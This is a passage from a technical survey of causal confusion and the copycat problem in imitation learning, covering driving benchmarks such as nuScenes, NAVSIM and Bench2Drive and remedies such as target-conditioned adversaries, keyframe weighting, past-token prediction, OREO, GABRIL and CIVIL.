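All these faults are easy to miss in open-loop evaluation, which compares a planner's output with recorded driving. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives in a simulator or on the road, so its own actions determine its later inputs. Bansal and colleagues compared a basic cloned model with their final model, which they had also trained on artificially disturbed paths and with penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The basic model predicted the expert's path more accurately on 10,000 recorded examples. But in simulated scenes with a parked car in the way, it hit the car about half the time, compared with 10% for the final model.

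Open-loop scores nevertheless became the usual way to compare planners on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. A planner predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and is scored on that path's average distance from the human driver's path and on how often it would hit something. An earlier program, AD-MLP, had scored well using only the car's own motion and past path. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a small network, Ego-MLP, that uses no camera images. They removed the past path, because a human driver had produced it, and kept the velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. Researchers call such information about the car "ego status". Li and colleagues compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based planners, and also measured how often each planner's path crossed the edge of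 the road.

| Planner | Mean distance error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |

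The network without cameras, Ego-MLP, matched the best planners on the two usual measures. This is mainly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so continuing its present motion is nearly always right for three seconds. The usual measures also didn't account for the edge of the road, where Ego-MLP did worse than either camera-based planner with ego status.

Li and colleagues then altered VAD's inputs. When they blanked the images, its object detection failed completely, but its distance error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%, so their description of its planning as largely unaffected is a little too strong. When they kept the images intact but halved the speed given to VAD, the distance error rose to 3.19 metres. Some sensitivity to speed is right, because a car at half the speed would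 be somewhere else three seconds later. But this error is more than twice that of the VAD version without any ego status, so the images did little to correct the false speed.

Removing ego status doesn't fix the benchmark, because its usual score, the average distance error, can still get worse when a planner turns more safely. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera planner without ego status, then added a task that taught the network to map the road. Collisions during turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, and road-edge crossings over the whole test fell from 4.26% to 2.60%. But the average distance error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, because turns made up only 13% of the test scenes and the mapping task made predictions worse on straight roads.

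The nuScenes results establish less about driving than the Wang and Codevilla experiments do, because speed is a legitimate input and none of the nuScenes planners' predictions affected what happened next. The results do show that open-loop scores rose for years without distinguishing planners that use their cameras from planners that hardly do.

### Newer benchmarks

The designers of NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real drives, tried to remove this advantage. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), they filtered out scenes that a planner could handle by keeping a constant velocity, and replaced the distance error with a short simulation. The planner receives the sensor data once and commits to a path for four seconds. *BLUE* (2026), which describes a driving model built on language and vision, gives the score as

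PDMS = NC · DAC · (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. The first two terms multiply everything else, so a path that leaves the road scores zero however closely it resembles the human's.

*Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 65.6 out of 100 for a network given only ego status (the car's own state, such as its speed). The same network scores 77.3 for staying on the drivable area. The paper's camera-based planner comes close to human performance.

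NAVSIM still can't reveal the inertia problem. It takes the planner's speed and history from the human driver and doesn't query the planner again during the four seconds. The stalls that Codevilla and colleagues counted lasted at least twice as long. *BLUE* likewise notes that the test doesn't model errors that compound in closed loop.

A harder version, NavHard, tests a planner away from the expert's route, but the planner still doesn't drive continuously. As *VLG-Drive* (2026) explains, NavHard first scores plans from 450 recorded scenes. It then scores new plans from 5,462 synthetic starting states around the place the human driver had reached four seconds later, giving more weight to states near the end of the planner's first path.

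Bench2Drive tests continuous driving in 44 interactive scenarios in CARLA, but its comfort score favoured cars that don't move. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent stationary, across eight models. Their corrected measure, based on distance travelled, reduced the correlation to 0.06. A policy with the inertia problem would have scored well for comfort under the old measure, though the benchmark scores driving separately.

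*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) introduces a benchmark based on real traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset. It pairs the same past motion with several destinations, which may require a lane change, a turn or driving straight on. A planner that relies on extrapolating past motion produces the same plan for every destination, so it must fail to reach some of them.

### Whether current systems still do it

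Researchers still treated the problem as unsolved in 2025 and 2026. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge in imitation learning. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) reports the same dilemma that LeCun and colleagues faced: a single frame doesn't show the speed of the vehicle ahead, but using several frames can lead the network to continue its own past motion.

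*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes planners' reliance on ego status to an architecture that mixes it with scene information before the planner receives either. Its AdaptiveAD planner processes the two separately and relies less on ego status, but the evidence comes from nuScenes and doesn't establish that the car would drive better. *CausalVAD* (2026) repeats the test with false speeds of zero and 100 metres per second and reports that its planner is robust to them. Its criterion for success is unclear, because the paper also argues that a sound causal model should make more errors or become less certain when the speed contradicts the images.

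Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show a similar dependence when given driving scenes. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), a correct hint about the car's own speed improved most models' predictions of its future speed, and a false hint lowered their scores below random guessing. When asked about another vehicle's speed, the models gave numbers that followed the car's own speed more closely than the other vehicle's. These tests measure answers to questions, so they don't show how often such a model would drive badly.

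Most of the newer remedies keep the history and try to determine when it is reliable. *Not All History Helps* (2026) points out that a planner's earlier plans are least reliable when the car brakes, stops or sets off again, which is also when the inertia problem appears. Its system, StableDrive, weights the previous plan according to the current input. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) presents CADET, a method that leaves the trained planner unchanged. CADET uses physics to determine which inputs can be causes, and corrects the planner's reliance on the others while the planner runs.

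## Imitators that repeat the last action

In the brake light, stop sign and red light failures, the imitator infers the expert's previous action and repeats it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when both the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can recover past actions from its observations. Two successive camera frames are enough for this recovery.

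Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. With 0 for the brake and 1 for the throttle, the recorded actions might be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. A policy that repeats the previous action gets every step right except the fifth, when the light has just changed. It would still make only one error if the driver waited for 100 steps and then drove for 100. But when the policy drives the car, it never releases the brake, which is the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues found.

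### Measuring repetition

Wen and colleagues tested for copying on six robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They hid the velocities and gave the clone the joint positions at the current and previous steps, so the robot's motion had to be inferred by comparing the two. They then recorded the actions of the expert and of the clone, and trained a small network on each set to predict every action from the nine before it, without any observations.

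On Hopper, the one-legged robot, predicting each action from earlier ones gave a mean squared error of 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The clone's lower error is a bad sign, because its actions follow almost automatically from what it has just done. The expert reacts to events such as a hard landing, which its earlier actions only partly reveal, so some of its actions are hard to predict. Some of the gap may be harmless, since a network trained on squared error averages out any randomness in the expert's actions. But the clones also failed in ways that looked like repetition. The two-legged Walker2d fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

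The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks, and the clone tended to earn less reward where the gap was larger. On Humanoid, the error in predicting the expert's actions was 39 times the error for the clone's, and the clone earned 11% of the expert's reward. On HalfCheetah, the ratio was 3.3 and the clone earned 61%. This comparison can't establish that copying causes the loss of reward, because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty and a harder task could produce both more copying and more falls. A better test is to reduce the copying within each task and see whether the reward rises.

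### Removing the previous action from the representation

Their remedy keeps both observations but limits the information the network can extract from them. An encoder E turns the observations into a list of numbers e, and a decoder F predicts the next action from e. A third network D, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from e, and the training penalises E when D succeeds.

A plain adversary of this kind removes too much, because the previous and next actions are nearly the same at most steps and hiding one also hides the other. Wen and colleagues therefore use a target-conditioned adversary, which gives D the correct next action as an extra input. In the traffic-light recording, when the next action is to press the throttle, D can predict that the previous action was the same, and this is wrong only at the step where the light changes. D can improve on that prediction only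 if e reveals that the previous action was different. The encoder can therefore keep whatever the two actions share without penalty, but a representation that simply stores the previous action is penalised.

The full objective is

min over E and F, max over D: ℓ(F(e), aₜ) + λ KL(p(e) ‖ N(0, I)) − α ℓ(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁),

averaged over the demonstrations, where aₜ is the expert's action at step t and ℓ is the squared error. The first term is ordinary cloning. In the second, the encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean μ, from which the program draws e, and pays a price for making this distribution differ from standard random noise. This information bottleneck discourages the encoder from passing on anything inessential. The third term is the adversary's error, which D tries to make small and E tries to make large. The constants λ and α set the strength of the two penalties.

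The table gives the average total reward per episode, and higher is better in every row.

| Task | Clone, current step only | Clone, two steps | Two steps with adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

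The actions also became less predictable in every task, which strengthens the case that copying had reduced reward. On Hopper, the prediction error rose from 0.0011 to 0.0023, still far below the expert's. Adding the second observation had helped the plain clone in five of the six tasks, so a policy can benefit from history and still copy more than it should.

The target-conditioned adversary made the clone worse at predicting the expert's actions. On Hopper, the clone trained with this adversary but without the bottleneck had about ten times the plain clone's error on held-out actions, yet it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). Giving D the next action increased the reward on Hopper, where the full method earned only 322 without it, but made no difference on Walker2d.

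Randomly deleting the past observation, as Bansal and colleagues did for their car, gave lower rewards than plain two-step cloning in five of the six tasks. De Haan and colleagues' mask search also did worse than the adversary on the four tasks where it could run, even though it could try out policies in the environment. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries did much better on Walker2d and Reacher, and about as well on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

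Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary did not significantly improve performance when the inputs were images. This seriously limits its use for cars and robot arms, where the copycat problem matters most.

### Giving more weight to the moments of change

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, took a simpler approach that works with images. They argue that cloning tends to learn to copy the last action when copying gives a lower training error than the policy that would earn the most reward. They don't present this as a rigorous theorem, but it fits the brake-light example, where the light rule made fewer errors on the recording than the detector rule.

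Copying makes its errors where the expert changes what it is doing, and the remedy is to make those errors more expensive:

1. Train a small network to predict each expert action from earlier actions alone.
2. Record its squared error at every step of the demonstrations, which the paper calls the action prediction error.
3. Give steps with a large error more weight, for example by counting those above a threshold several times.
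4. Clone the expert as usual, using these weights.

In the brake-light recording, copying the last action fails at the 20 steps where a stop begins or ends. If each of these steps counts five times, the light rule's weighted error rises from 2% to 9%, while the detector rule's stays near 3%. The previously most accurate rule, braking only when the light is on and the detector fires, now has an error of about 5% because it misses the beginning of every stop. With any weight above about three, the detector alone is the best possible rule based on these two signals.

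The main test used dense traffic in the CARLA driving simulator, with the current frame and six earlier ones as input. All the policies already included Codevilla and colleagues' speed prediction. Wen and colleagues also ran a version in which no policy received the car's speed. The first two results columns in the table give the percentage of successful test drives in these two versions. The last column comes from a later experiment without speed, described below.

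| Method | Wen and colleagues, speed given | Wen and colleagues, speed hidden | Chuang and colleagues, speed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 9.2 ± 2.4 | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| Seven frames | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 25.7 ± 1.0 | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
| Seven frames, adversary | 35.7 ± 3.6 | 27.4 ± 4.1 | 31.2 ± 5.2 |
| Seven frames, DAgger | 35.2 ± 3.1 | 28.3 ± 3.5 | 42.7 ± 5.7 |
| Seven frames, keyframe weights | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 36.8 ± 5.8 | 41.9 ± 6.2 |
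| Seven frames, residual prediction | – | – | 52.0 ± 2.3 |

When the policies were given their speed, keyframe weighting only brought the seven-frame policy back to the level of the single-frame one, so the extra frames no longer hurt performance but didn't improve it either. Wen and colleagues suggest that speed was nearly the only useful information missing from a single frame in this test, since the training data came mostly from light traffic. When speed was hidden, the earlier frames became necessary, and keyframe weighting scored 11 percentage points higher than plain seven-frame cloning.

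When Wen and colleagues made the weights too large, the car handled ordinary driving poorly and sometimes failed to stay in its lane. The method could also give high weights to mistakes in the recordings, because an expert's slip is as hard to predict as a response to a green light. Boosting, a standard technique that gives more weight to examples the clone predicts poorly, reduced the success rate to 3% with speed as an input and 10% without it.

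### Predicting the change in action

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, changed the network's training target instead of the weights. Their network's memory module receives all seven frames and learns to predict the difference between the expert's present and previous actions, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. In the traffic-light sequence, this difference is zero at every step except the one where the light turns green. Repeating the previous action doesn't predict when that step will come, so the module has to detect whatever makes the expert change actions.

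The second part chooses the action from the current frame and the features the memory module extracts. Chuang and colleagues block the second part's training signal from reaching the memory module, which would otherwise learn to pass on the previous action again. Both parts are necessary, and every test drive failed when the memory module drove alone.

Their method succeeded in 52% of drives in dense traffic, ten percentage points more than keyframe weighting, and it also led in new weather and in a new town. Predicting the change seems to account for only part of the gain. When they trained the memory module in the same two-part network to predict the *previous* action, which ought to encourage copying, it still succeeded in 47% of drives, compared with 34% for plain cloning. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from separating the history from the current frame and blocking the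 training signal between them.

Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying by altering the frames the policy saw. They took recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to have been standing still, although nothing in the current scene gave it a reason to stop. The plain seven-frame policy switched to stopping in 41% of cases, the keyframe policy in 23% and their own in 16%. This test gives more direct evidence of copying than the predictability measure because it changes the history while keeping the current scene fixed.

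### Diffusion policies that neglect their past actions

The policies described so far use regression, so they predict a single action for each input. Many newer robot-arm policies use diffusion. A diffusion policy fills in the robot's next movements with random numbers, then uses the observations to remove the noise step by step until the sequence is usable. Each run can produce a different sequence, so the policy can represent several ways of doing the same task.

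In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the predictability measure gave opposite results for regression and diffusion policies. They divided the error in predicting the expert's actions by the error in predicting the policy's, so a ratio above one means the policy is more repetitive than the expert. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, regression policies had ratios above one, as in the 2020 experiments, while diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.1 to 0.01. The researchers conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of their past actions, even when given a long history.

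Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output the actions it has already taken along with the future ones, so it must retain information about the past that the adversary is designed to remove. While it works, the robot can also sample several candidate sequences and carry out the one whose reconstructed past best matches what it actually did. This selection raised success by about five percentage points on three difficult tasks.

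The next table gives success rates in per cent for six simulated tasks. "Short" policies received two frames and "long" ones received 16. In Block Return, the robot moves a block to the centre and must remember where to put it back. Long Square also requires memory.

| Policy | Push-T | Square | Tool Hang | Transport | Block Return | Long Square | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, short | 67 | 79 | 51 | 60 | 28 | 12 | 50 |
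| Diffusion, long | 59 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Diffusion, long, past-token prediction | 62 | 89 | 75 | 67 | 98 | 93 | 81 |
| Regression, short | 64 | 19 | 14 | 48 | 43 | 0 | 31 |
| Regression, long | 31 | 78 | 40 | 51 | 100 | 89 | 65 |
| Regression, long, past-token prediction | 40 | 74 | 41 | 63 | 99 | 90 | 68 |

A longer history greatly improved diffusion policies that used past-token prediction, but severely hurt those that didn't. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as counting two scoops, the long-history policy with past-token prediction succeeded in 70% of attempts on average. The short-history policy succeeded in 15%, and the long-history policy without past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

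Torne and colleagues measured the ratios on Square, Tool Hang and Transport. On these tasks, the long-history regression policies were more repetitive than the expert but still outperformed the short-history ones, so a ratio above one doesn't show that adding history made a policy worse.

A very low ratio is also ambiguous, because both sampling and the erratic movements of a failing robot make actions less predictable. The long-history diffusion policy never succeeded at Tool Hang or Transport, so failure may partly explain its unpredictability. Past-token prediction moved the ratio close to one and also raised success, which fits Torne and colleagues' explanation but doesn't rule out failure as a partial cause of the low ratio.

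### Keeping a few moments from the past

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute the problem to the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A robot that misses a grasp twice has a history unlike any in the demonstrations, even if its current situation is ordinary.

Their method, Big Picture Policies, gives a diffusion policy the current observation and a few keyframes from the past. The keyframes show relevant events described by an engineer, such as picking up a mug, whereas the 2021 keyframes were moments when the expert's action changed unexpectedly. A general vision-language model checks for these events about once a second while the robot works. Two histories that differ only in the number of missed grasps then give the policy nearly the same input. The selection leaves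 out most of the closely spaced frames from which a policy could work out its latest movement, so it probably weakens the second condition for copying as well.

Mark and colleagues tested the method on a real two-armed robot. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for Stacking Puzzle, where they give the average share of the task completed.

| Policy | Mug Replacement | Stacking Puzzle | Marshmallows | Drawer Search | Average |
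|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0 | 6.5 | 40 | 11.1 | 14.4 |
| Plain history | 5 | 21 | 25 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Past-token prediction | 40 | 52 | 35 | 0 | 31.8 |
| Big Picture Policies | 60 | 56 | 65 | 33.3 | 53.6 |

The paper describes this as a success rate 70% higher than the best alternative's. The difference is 22 percentage points. The average includes partial scores for Stacking Puzzle, which both leading methods fully completed in only 2 of 18 attempts.

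Past-token prediction helped considerably with the mugs and the puzzle, but little or not at all with the other two tasks. Mark and colleagues attribute the difference to what the past actions reveal. In the puzzle, a policy can reconstruct its past movements only if it knows which pieces it has already placed, and it needs the same information to choose the next piece. In Drawer Search, the arm pulls back in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so a policy could reproduce that movement without knowing whether to try the drawer again.

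A further experiment supports their emphasis on coverage. In a simulated task, the robot had to enter a fixed seven-digit code. Mark and colleagues trained the policy's image network to predict how many buttons the robot had already pressed, which determines the correct next button. The predictions became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the task score fell from 56% to 19%.

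More data can also solve the problem. With enough demonstrations of Mug Replacement, the policy with plain history matched Big Picture Policies, although its performance first got worse as the dataset grew. The keyframe method needs much less data, but someone has to define the events for each task, and the vision-language model takes three to five seconds per query. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes pressed the finish button too early because the model had misclassified an empty-handed drop as a successful scoop.

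### Contexts of up to 80 steps

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (June 2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues dispute the claim that a long history usually ruins a diffusion policy. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the task, the amount of data, the network and the number of past observations (up to 80 in simulation).

With a suitable network, long histories often worked without any special remedy. On Lift, in which the robot picks up an object, longer histories didn't lower the success rate at any data size. On Push-T and Square, they lowered it with half the usual data, but the drop shrank with more demonstrations. Two other tasks required the robot to remember where a block had started. Long histories worked with half the usual data when the task was to grasp the block, but needed the full amount for pushing, which is harder to control.

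In those two memory tasks, the policies that returned the block usually put it in the right place, so most failures came from poor pushing or grasping rather than from poor memory. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that overfitting to limited data is the cause. To address this, they train one policy on a mixture of short and long histories. With half the usual data, this policy succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best ordinary long-history policy, depending on the task.

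The design of the network made a large difference. The best design kept the information from each time step separate, so the part generating the movements could draw on individual time steps. A more common design, which merges all the observations into one long list, needed more data to do as well with long histories. The diffusion transformer, the type Torne and colleagues had used, largely failed, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it.

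### Whether the findings conflict

The opposite predictability ratios are compatible because they come from different kinds of policy. Torne and colleagues' regression policies reproduced the repetition that Wen and colleagues had found, and only their diffusion policies showed the reverse. The remedies also conflict less than they seem to, because information about the previous action does no harm if the policy also responds to the present scene. Past-token prediction did little harm to the regression policies, and Chuang and colleagues' driving policy improved even when its memory module learned to predict the previous action.

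The disagreement about why long-history diffusion policies fail is harder to resolve, partly because the two groups mean different things by "plain history". Agarwal and colleagues' plain-history policies already predicted their past actions, as the original diffusion-policy code recommends. Some of them still failed, so past-token prediction is not sufficient to prevent failure. The policies that succeeded don't show that it is unnecessary, because they used it too. Mark and colleagues trained plain-history policies that did not predict past actions but still avoided complete failure in simulation. They attribute this largely to training the policy to predict 50 future movements at once, because performance was much worse when it predicted only ten.

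The three groups also disagree about how freezing the image network affects performance. To save memory, Torne and colleagues trained the network on short histories and then froze it, and they report that this didn't affect performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing contributed to the success of past-token prediction, except in the block-pushing task. Mark and colleagues found that freezing lowered the score on the code-entry task from 55.5% to 43.5%. They had trained their frozen network on single observations, while Torne and colleagues had used pairs. This may explain part of the difference between their results, but the tasks and the rest of the networks differed too.

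A low predictability ratio doesn't rule out causal confusion in diffusion policies. In the marshmallow task, Mark and colleagues' plain-history robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. It wasn't repeating its last action, so a measure of repetition could easily miss the fault. Agarwal and colleagues say that how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies still needs rigorous study. Changing the history while keeping the current scene the same, as Chuang and colleagues did, would test for causal confusion more directly than either the predictability ratio or the success rate.

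## Atari and robot images in which the causes must first be found

De Haan and colleagues could hide the previous action in MountainCar because it was one of three separate inputs. But a greyscale Atari frame of 84 × 84 pixels consists of 7,056 numbers, and none of them represents an object such as the ball. The ball covers a few pixels, which change as it moves, so hiding a fixed set of pixels can't hide it. To find out whether the expert was responding to the ball or to something else, a learner first needs a representation that separates the ball from everything else.

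Confusion of this kind also arises without a planted cue. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) cloned one policy from ordinary Pong frames and another from frames with the scores covered. The policy trained on ordinary frames played poorly whether or not the scores were visible, while the other played adequately in both cases. The score correlates with the expert's actions, but a player doesn't need it to return the ball.

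### What recordings alone cannot identify

Causal representation learning is the attempt to turn raw data such as pixels into separate variables that match the real causes and effects, and to find the causal links between them. A variable or link is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possibility for it. Neither is identifiable in general from passive data, which is data recorded without intervening.

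Suppose two independent quantities, the paddle's height p and the scoreboard's brightness q, determine every image, and both follow a standard normal distribution. An encoder could output p and q, or it could output (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal and let a decoder redraw every image equally well. Collecting more images would therefore give no reason to prefer either pair. But only the first pair is useful to a method that hides inputs, as the rotated MountainCar inputs showed.

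Even when the variables are known, the direction of the causal arrows between them is ambiguous. Suppose two switches, X and Y, are each on half the time and agree 80% of the time. Y may be a coin flip that X usually copies, or X may be a coin flip that Y usually copies. Both accounts predict the same recordings. They differ only when someone turns X on by hand, in which case Y is on 50% of the time under the first account and 80% under the second. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, explain that passive data can settle such a question only with additional assumptions about how the data arise. Data from a changed environment can also help. If someone tampers with Y and the distribution of X changes, the arrow runs from Y to X.

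In imitation learning, the order of events rules out some causal links, since an observation made before an action can't be its effect. But the pedestrian and the brake light both come before the driver's next action, so timing alone doesn't show which one the driver responds to.

### Hiding whole objects at random

Park and colleagues avoid the question of which object is the cause. Their method, OREO (object-aware regularization), hides random objects during training so that the policy can't depend too heavily on any one of them. It works in two stages:

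1. Train a network called a VQ-VAE to compress each image into a grid of cells and then redraw it. Each cell must use one of 512 shared codes. Cells that show similar things, such as paddles or background, tend to receive the same code or similar ones.
2. Clone the expert with a second image network that starts as a copy of the first. For every training image, flip a coin for each code, and hide all the cells with that code if the coin comes up tails.

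The second stage minimises −log π(a | f(s) ⊙ M), where f(s) is the grid of image features, a is the expert's action and M is the mask. Cells with the same code always have the same mask value.

Hiding cells together matters because a nuisance variable usually covers several of them. If a digit covers four cells and training hides each cell independently half the time, at least one stays visible in 15 cases out of 16. If all four share a code, so that training hides them together, the whole digit disappears half the time.

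The main test used 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, as in the 2019 experiments, and a single frame as input. The table gives human-normalised scores, where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Dropout hides single units of the feature grid, and DropBlock hides square patches. The mask search is listed without its search stage, so it only trains with random masks.

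| Method | Digit shown: mean | Digit shown: median | No digit: mean | No digit: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 73.2 | 44.1 | 82.0 | 46.7 |
| Mask search, without searching | 71.7 | 36.2 | 85.4 | 36.8 |
| Dropout | 79.0 | 47.4 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| DropBlock | 91.7 | 49.8 | 99.0 | 47.7 |
| OREO | 105.6 | 51.2 | 114.9 | 53.6 |

OREO raised the mean score by about 32 percentage points with the digit and 33 without it. Adding the digit lowered cloning's mean by 8.8 points and OREO's by 9.3, or 11% and 8% of their scores, so OREO did little to stop the policy from using the digit. Most of OREO's gain must have another source. Park and colleagues attribute the gain without the digit to a reduction in naturally occurring causal confusion, such as reliance on the score in Pong, but a reduction in ordinary overfitting would produce the same figures.

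The median rose by only seven points in both versions, so a few games account for much of the higher mean. With the digit, the score in the racing game Enduro rose from 241 to 523, but in Asterix it fell from 292 to 181. Without the digit, OREO scored 0 in DemonAttack, where cloning scored 239.

Park and colleagues also rebuilt the 2019 mask search for images, but policies that used its encoder's features predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until the encoder was also trained to predict actions. An encoder trained only to reconstruct frames can leave out a ball a few pixels wide with little increase in error. After the change, searching for the best mask over 100 episodes improved the scores slightly, but OREO still scored higher on most of the six games they compared.

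In the CARLA driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles. Plain dropout reached 59% and 26%, so hiding features at random was enough to produce more than half of the improvement. OREO hides each code with the same probability, whether it belongs to a cause or to a nuisance variable. A method needs information that the images and actions don't contain to treat the two differently.

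### Recording where people look

The expert's gaze is one source of such information. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes and driving in CARLA for 71 minutes. They assume that people look at what matters for their decision, and that changing a nuisance variable wouldn't change where people look.

For each frame, the program builds a gaze map g, which is bright where the player was looking and dark elsewhere. It adds fainter, wider spots for where the player looked shortly before and shortly after, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things that are about to matter. The program also makes a map φ of where the image network is most active, by averaging the size of the activations at each position. Training then minimises

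L = L_BC + λ · average of ‖φ − g‖²,

where L_BC is the usual cloning loss and λ sets the weight of the gaze term. The policy needs no eye tracker once training is over.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy is robust to nuisance variables if their assumption holds and the gaze map contains everything the policy uses. They don't want the second condition to hold in practice, because knowing where a player looked is not enough to choose an action, and a policy that always took the same action would also count as robust. The proof therefore motivates the gaze term but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy ignores the nuisance variables.

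The next table gives the average improvement over plain cloning, as a percentage of the cloned policy's score in each game. Gaze dropout, an older method, uses gaze to decide which image features to hide, and it also needs gaze information during play.

| Method | Normal games | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Gaze dropout | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
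| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Gaze dropout with GABRIL | 22.7 | 32.7 |

GABRIL and OREO did equally well on the normal games, but when the digit was on screen, GABRIL's advantage over cloning doubled while OREO's shrank slightly. In the published scores, averaged over the 15 games, the digit lowered the cloned policy's score by 30%, OREO's by 31% and GABRIL's by 22%. Gaze therefore reduced reliance on the planted cue, though most of the loss remained.

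According to the paper's abstract, GABRIL's improvement in Atari was 179% more than that of other methods. This figure compares gains over cloning, so it doesn't mean that game scores nearly tripled. In CARLA, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. It beat the other methods tested there, which didn't include OREO because OREO trains slowly.

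Gaze is easy to record at a monitor but harder to record in a workshop or kitchen. In two games, the method worked reasonably well when only 20% of the frames had gaze data. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts sometimes look at distractions, and that they didn't design the method for the copycat problem. A gaze map shows where the relevant object is in the image, but it can't indicate that a policy should use a car's present position and ignore the movement that several frames reveal.

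### Marking the cup and naming it

A teacher can also identify the relevant objects deliberately. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) begin *CIVIL* with a robot that learns from demonstrations to pick up a cup. A bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration, and the paper uses linear regression to show why the robot can't work out which object matters.

Let c and b be the positions of the cup and the bowl along the counter, each measured from its own average in the demonstrations. If the bowl is always 20 centimetres to the left of the cup, then c = b every time. The teacher moves the gripper to the cup, but every rule of the form

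gripper position = w·c + (1 − w)·b

fits the demonstrations perfectly. More generally, if the true weights are W* and V is any set of weights that gives zero on all the recorded inputs, then W* + V fits just as well as W*. The standard way to choose among these solutions takes the smallest weights, which here means w = ½. If someone now moves the bowl 30 centimetres and leaves the cup alone, the gripper ends up 15 centimetres from the cup. More demonstrations won't help as long as the bowl keeps its place.

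Dai and colleagues also claim that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Their derivation doesn't support this. In their regression model, the variance of each estimated weight is σ_ε²/(Nσ_φ²), where N is the number of samples, σ_ε² is the variance of the teacher's errors, and σ_φ² is the variance of the features. This variance doesn't depend on the number of features, so the total squared error grows only in proportion to that number. Compact features still reduce the data needed, but by much less than the paper claims.

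Their method, CIVIL, gives the robot the missing information in the following way:

1. The teacher sticks small printed tags on the relevant objects, which lets the camera track their positions.
2. While demonstrating the task, the teacher names what matters, for example "pick up the cup".
3. A segmentation program finds the tagged and named objects, and blacks out the rest of each image. It also paints over the tags.
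4. An image network and a policy learn from the blacked-out images. Some of the network's features must match the tag positions, and the others can represent anything else that helps to predict the action, such as whether a lamp is on.
5. A second image network learns to produce the same features from the complete images, so the robot can later work without tags or instructions.

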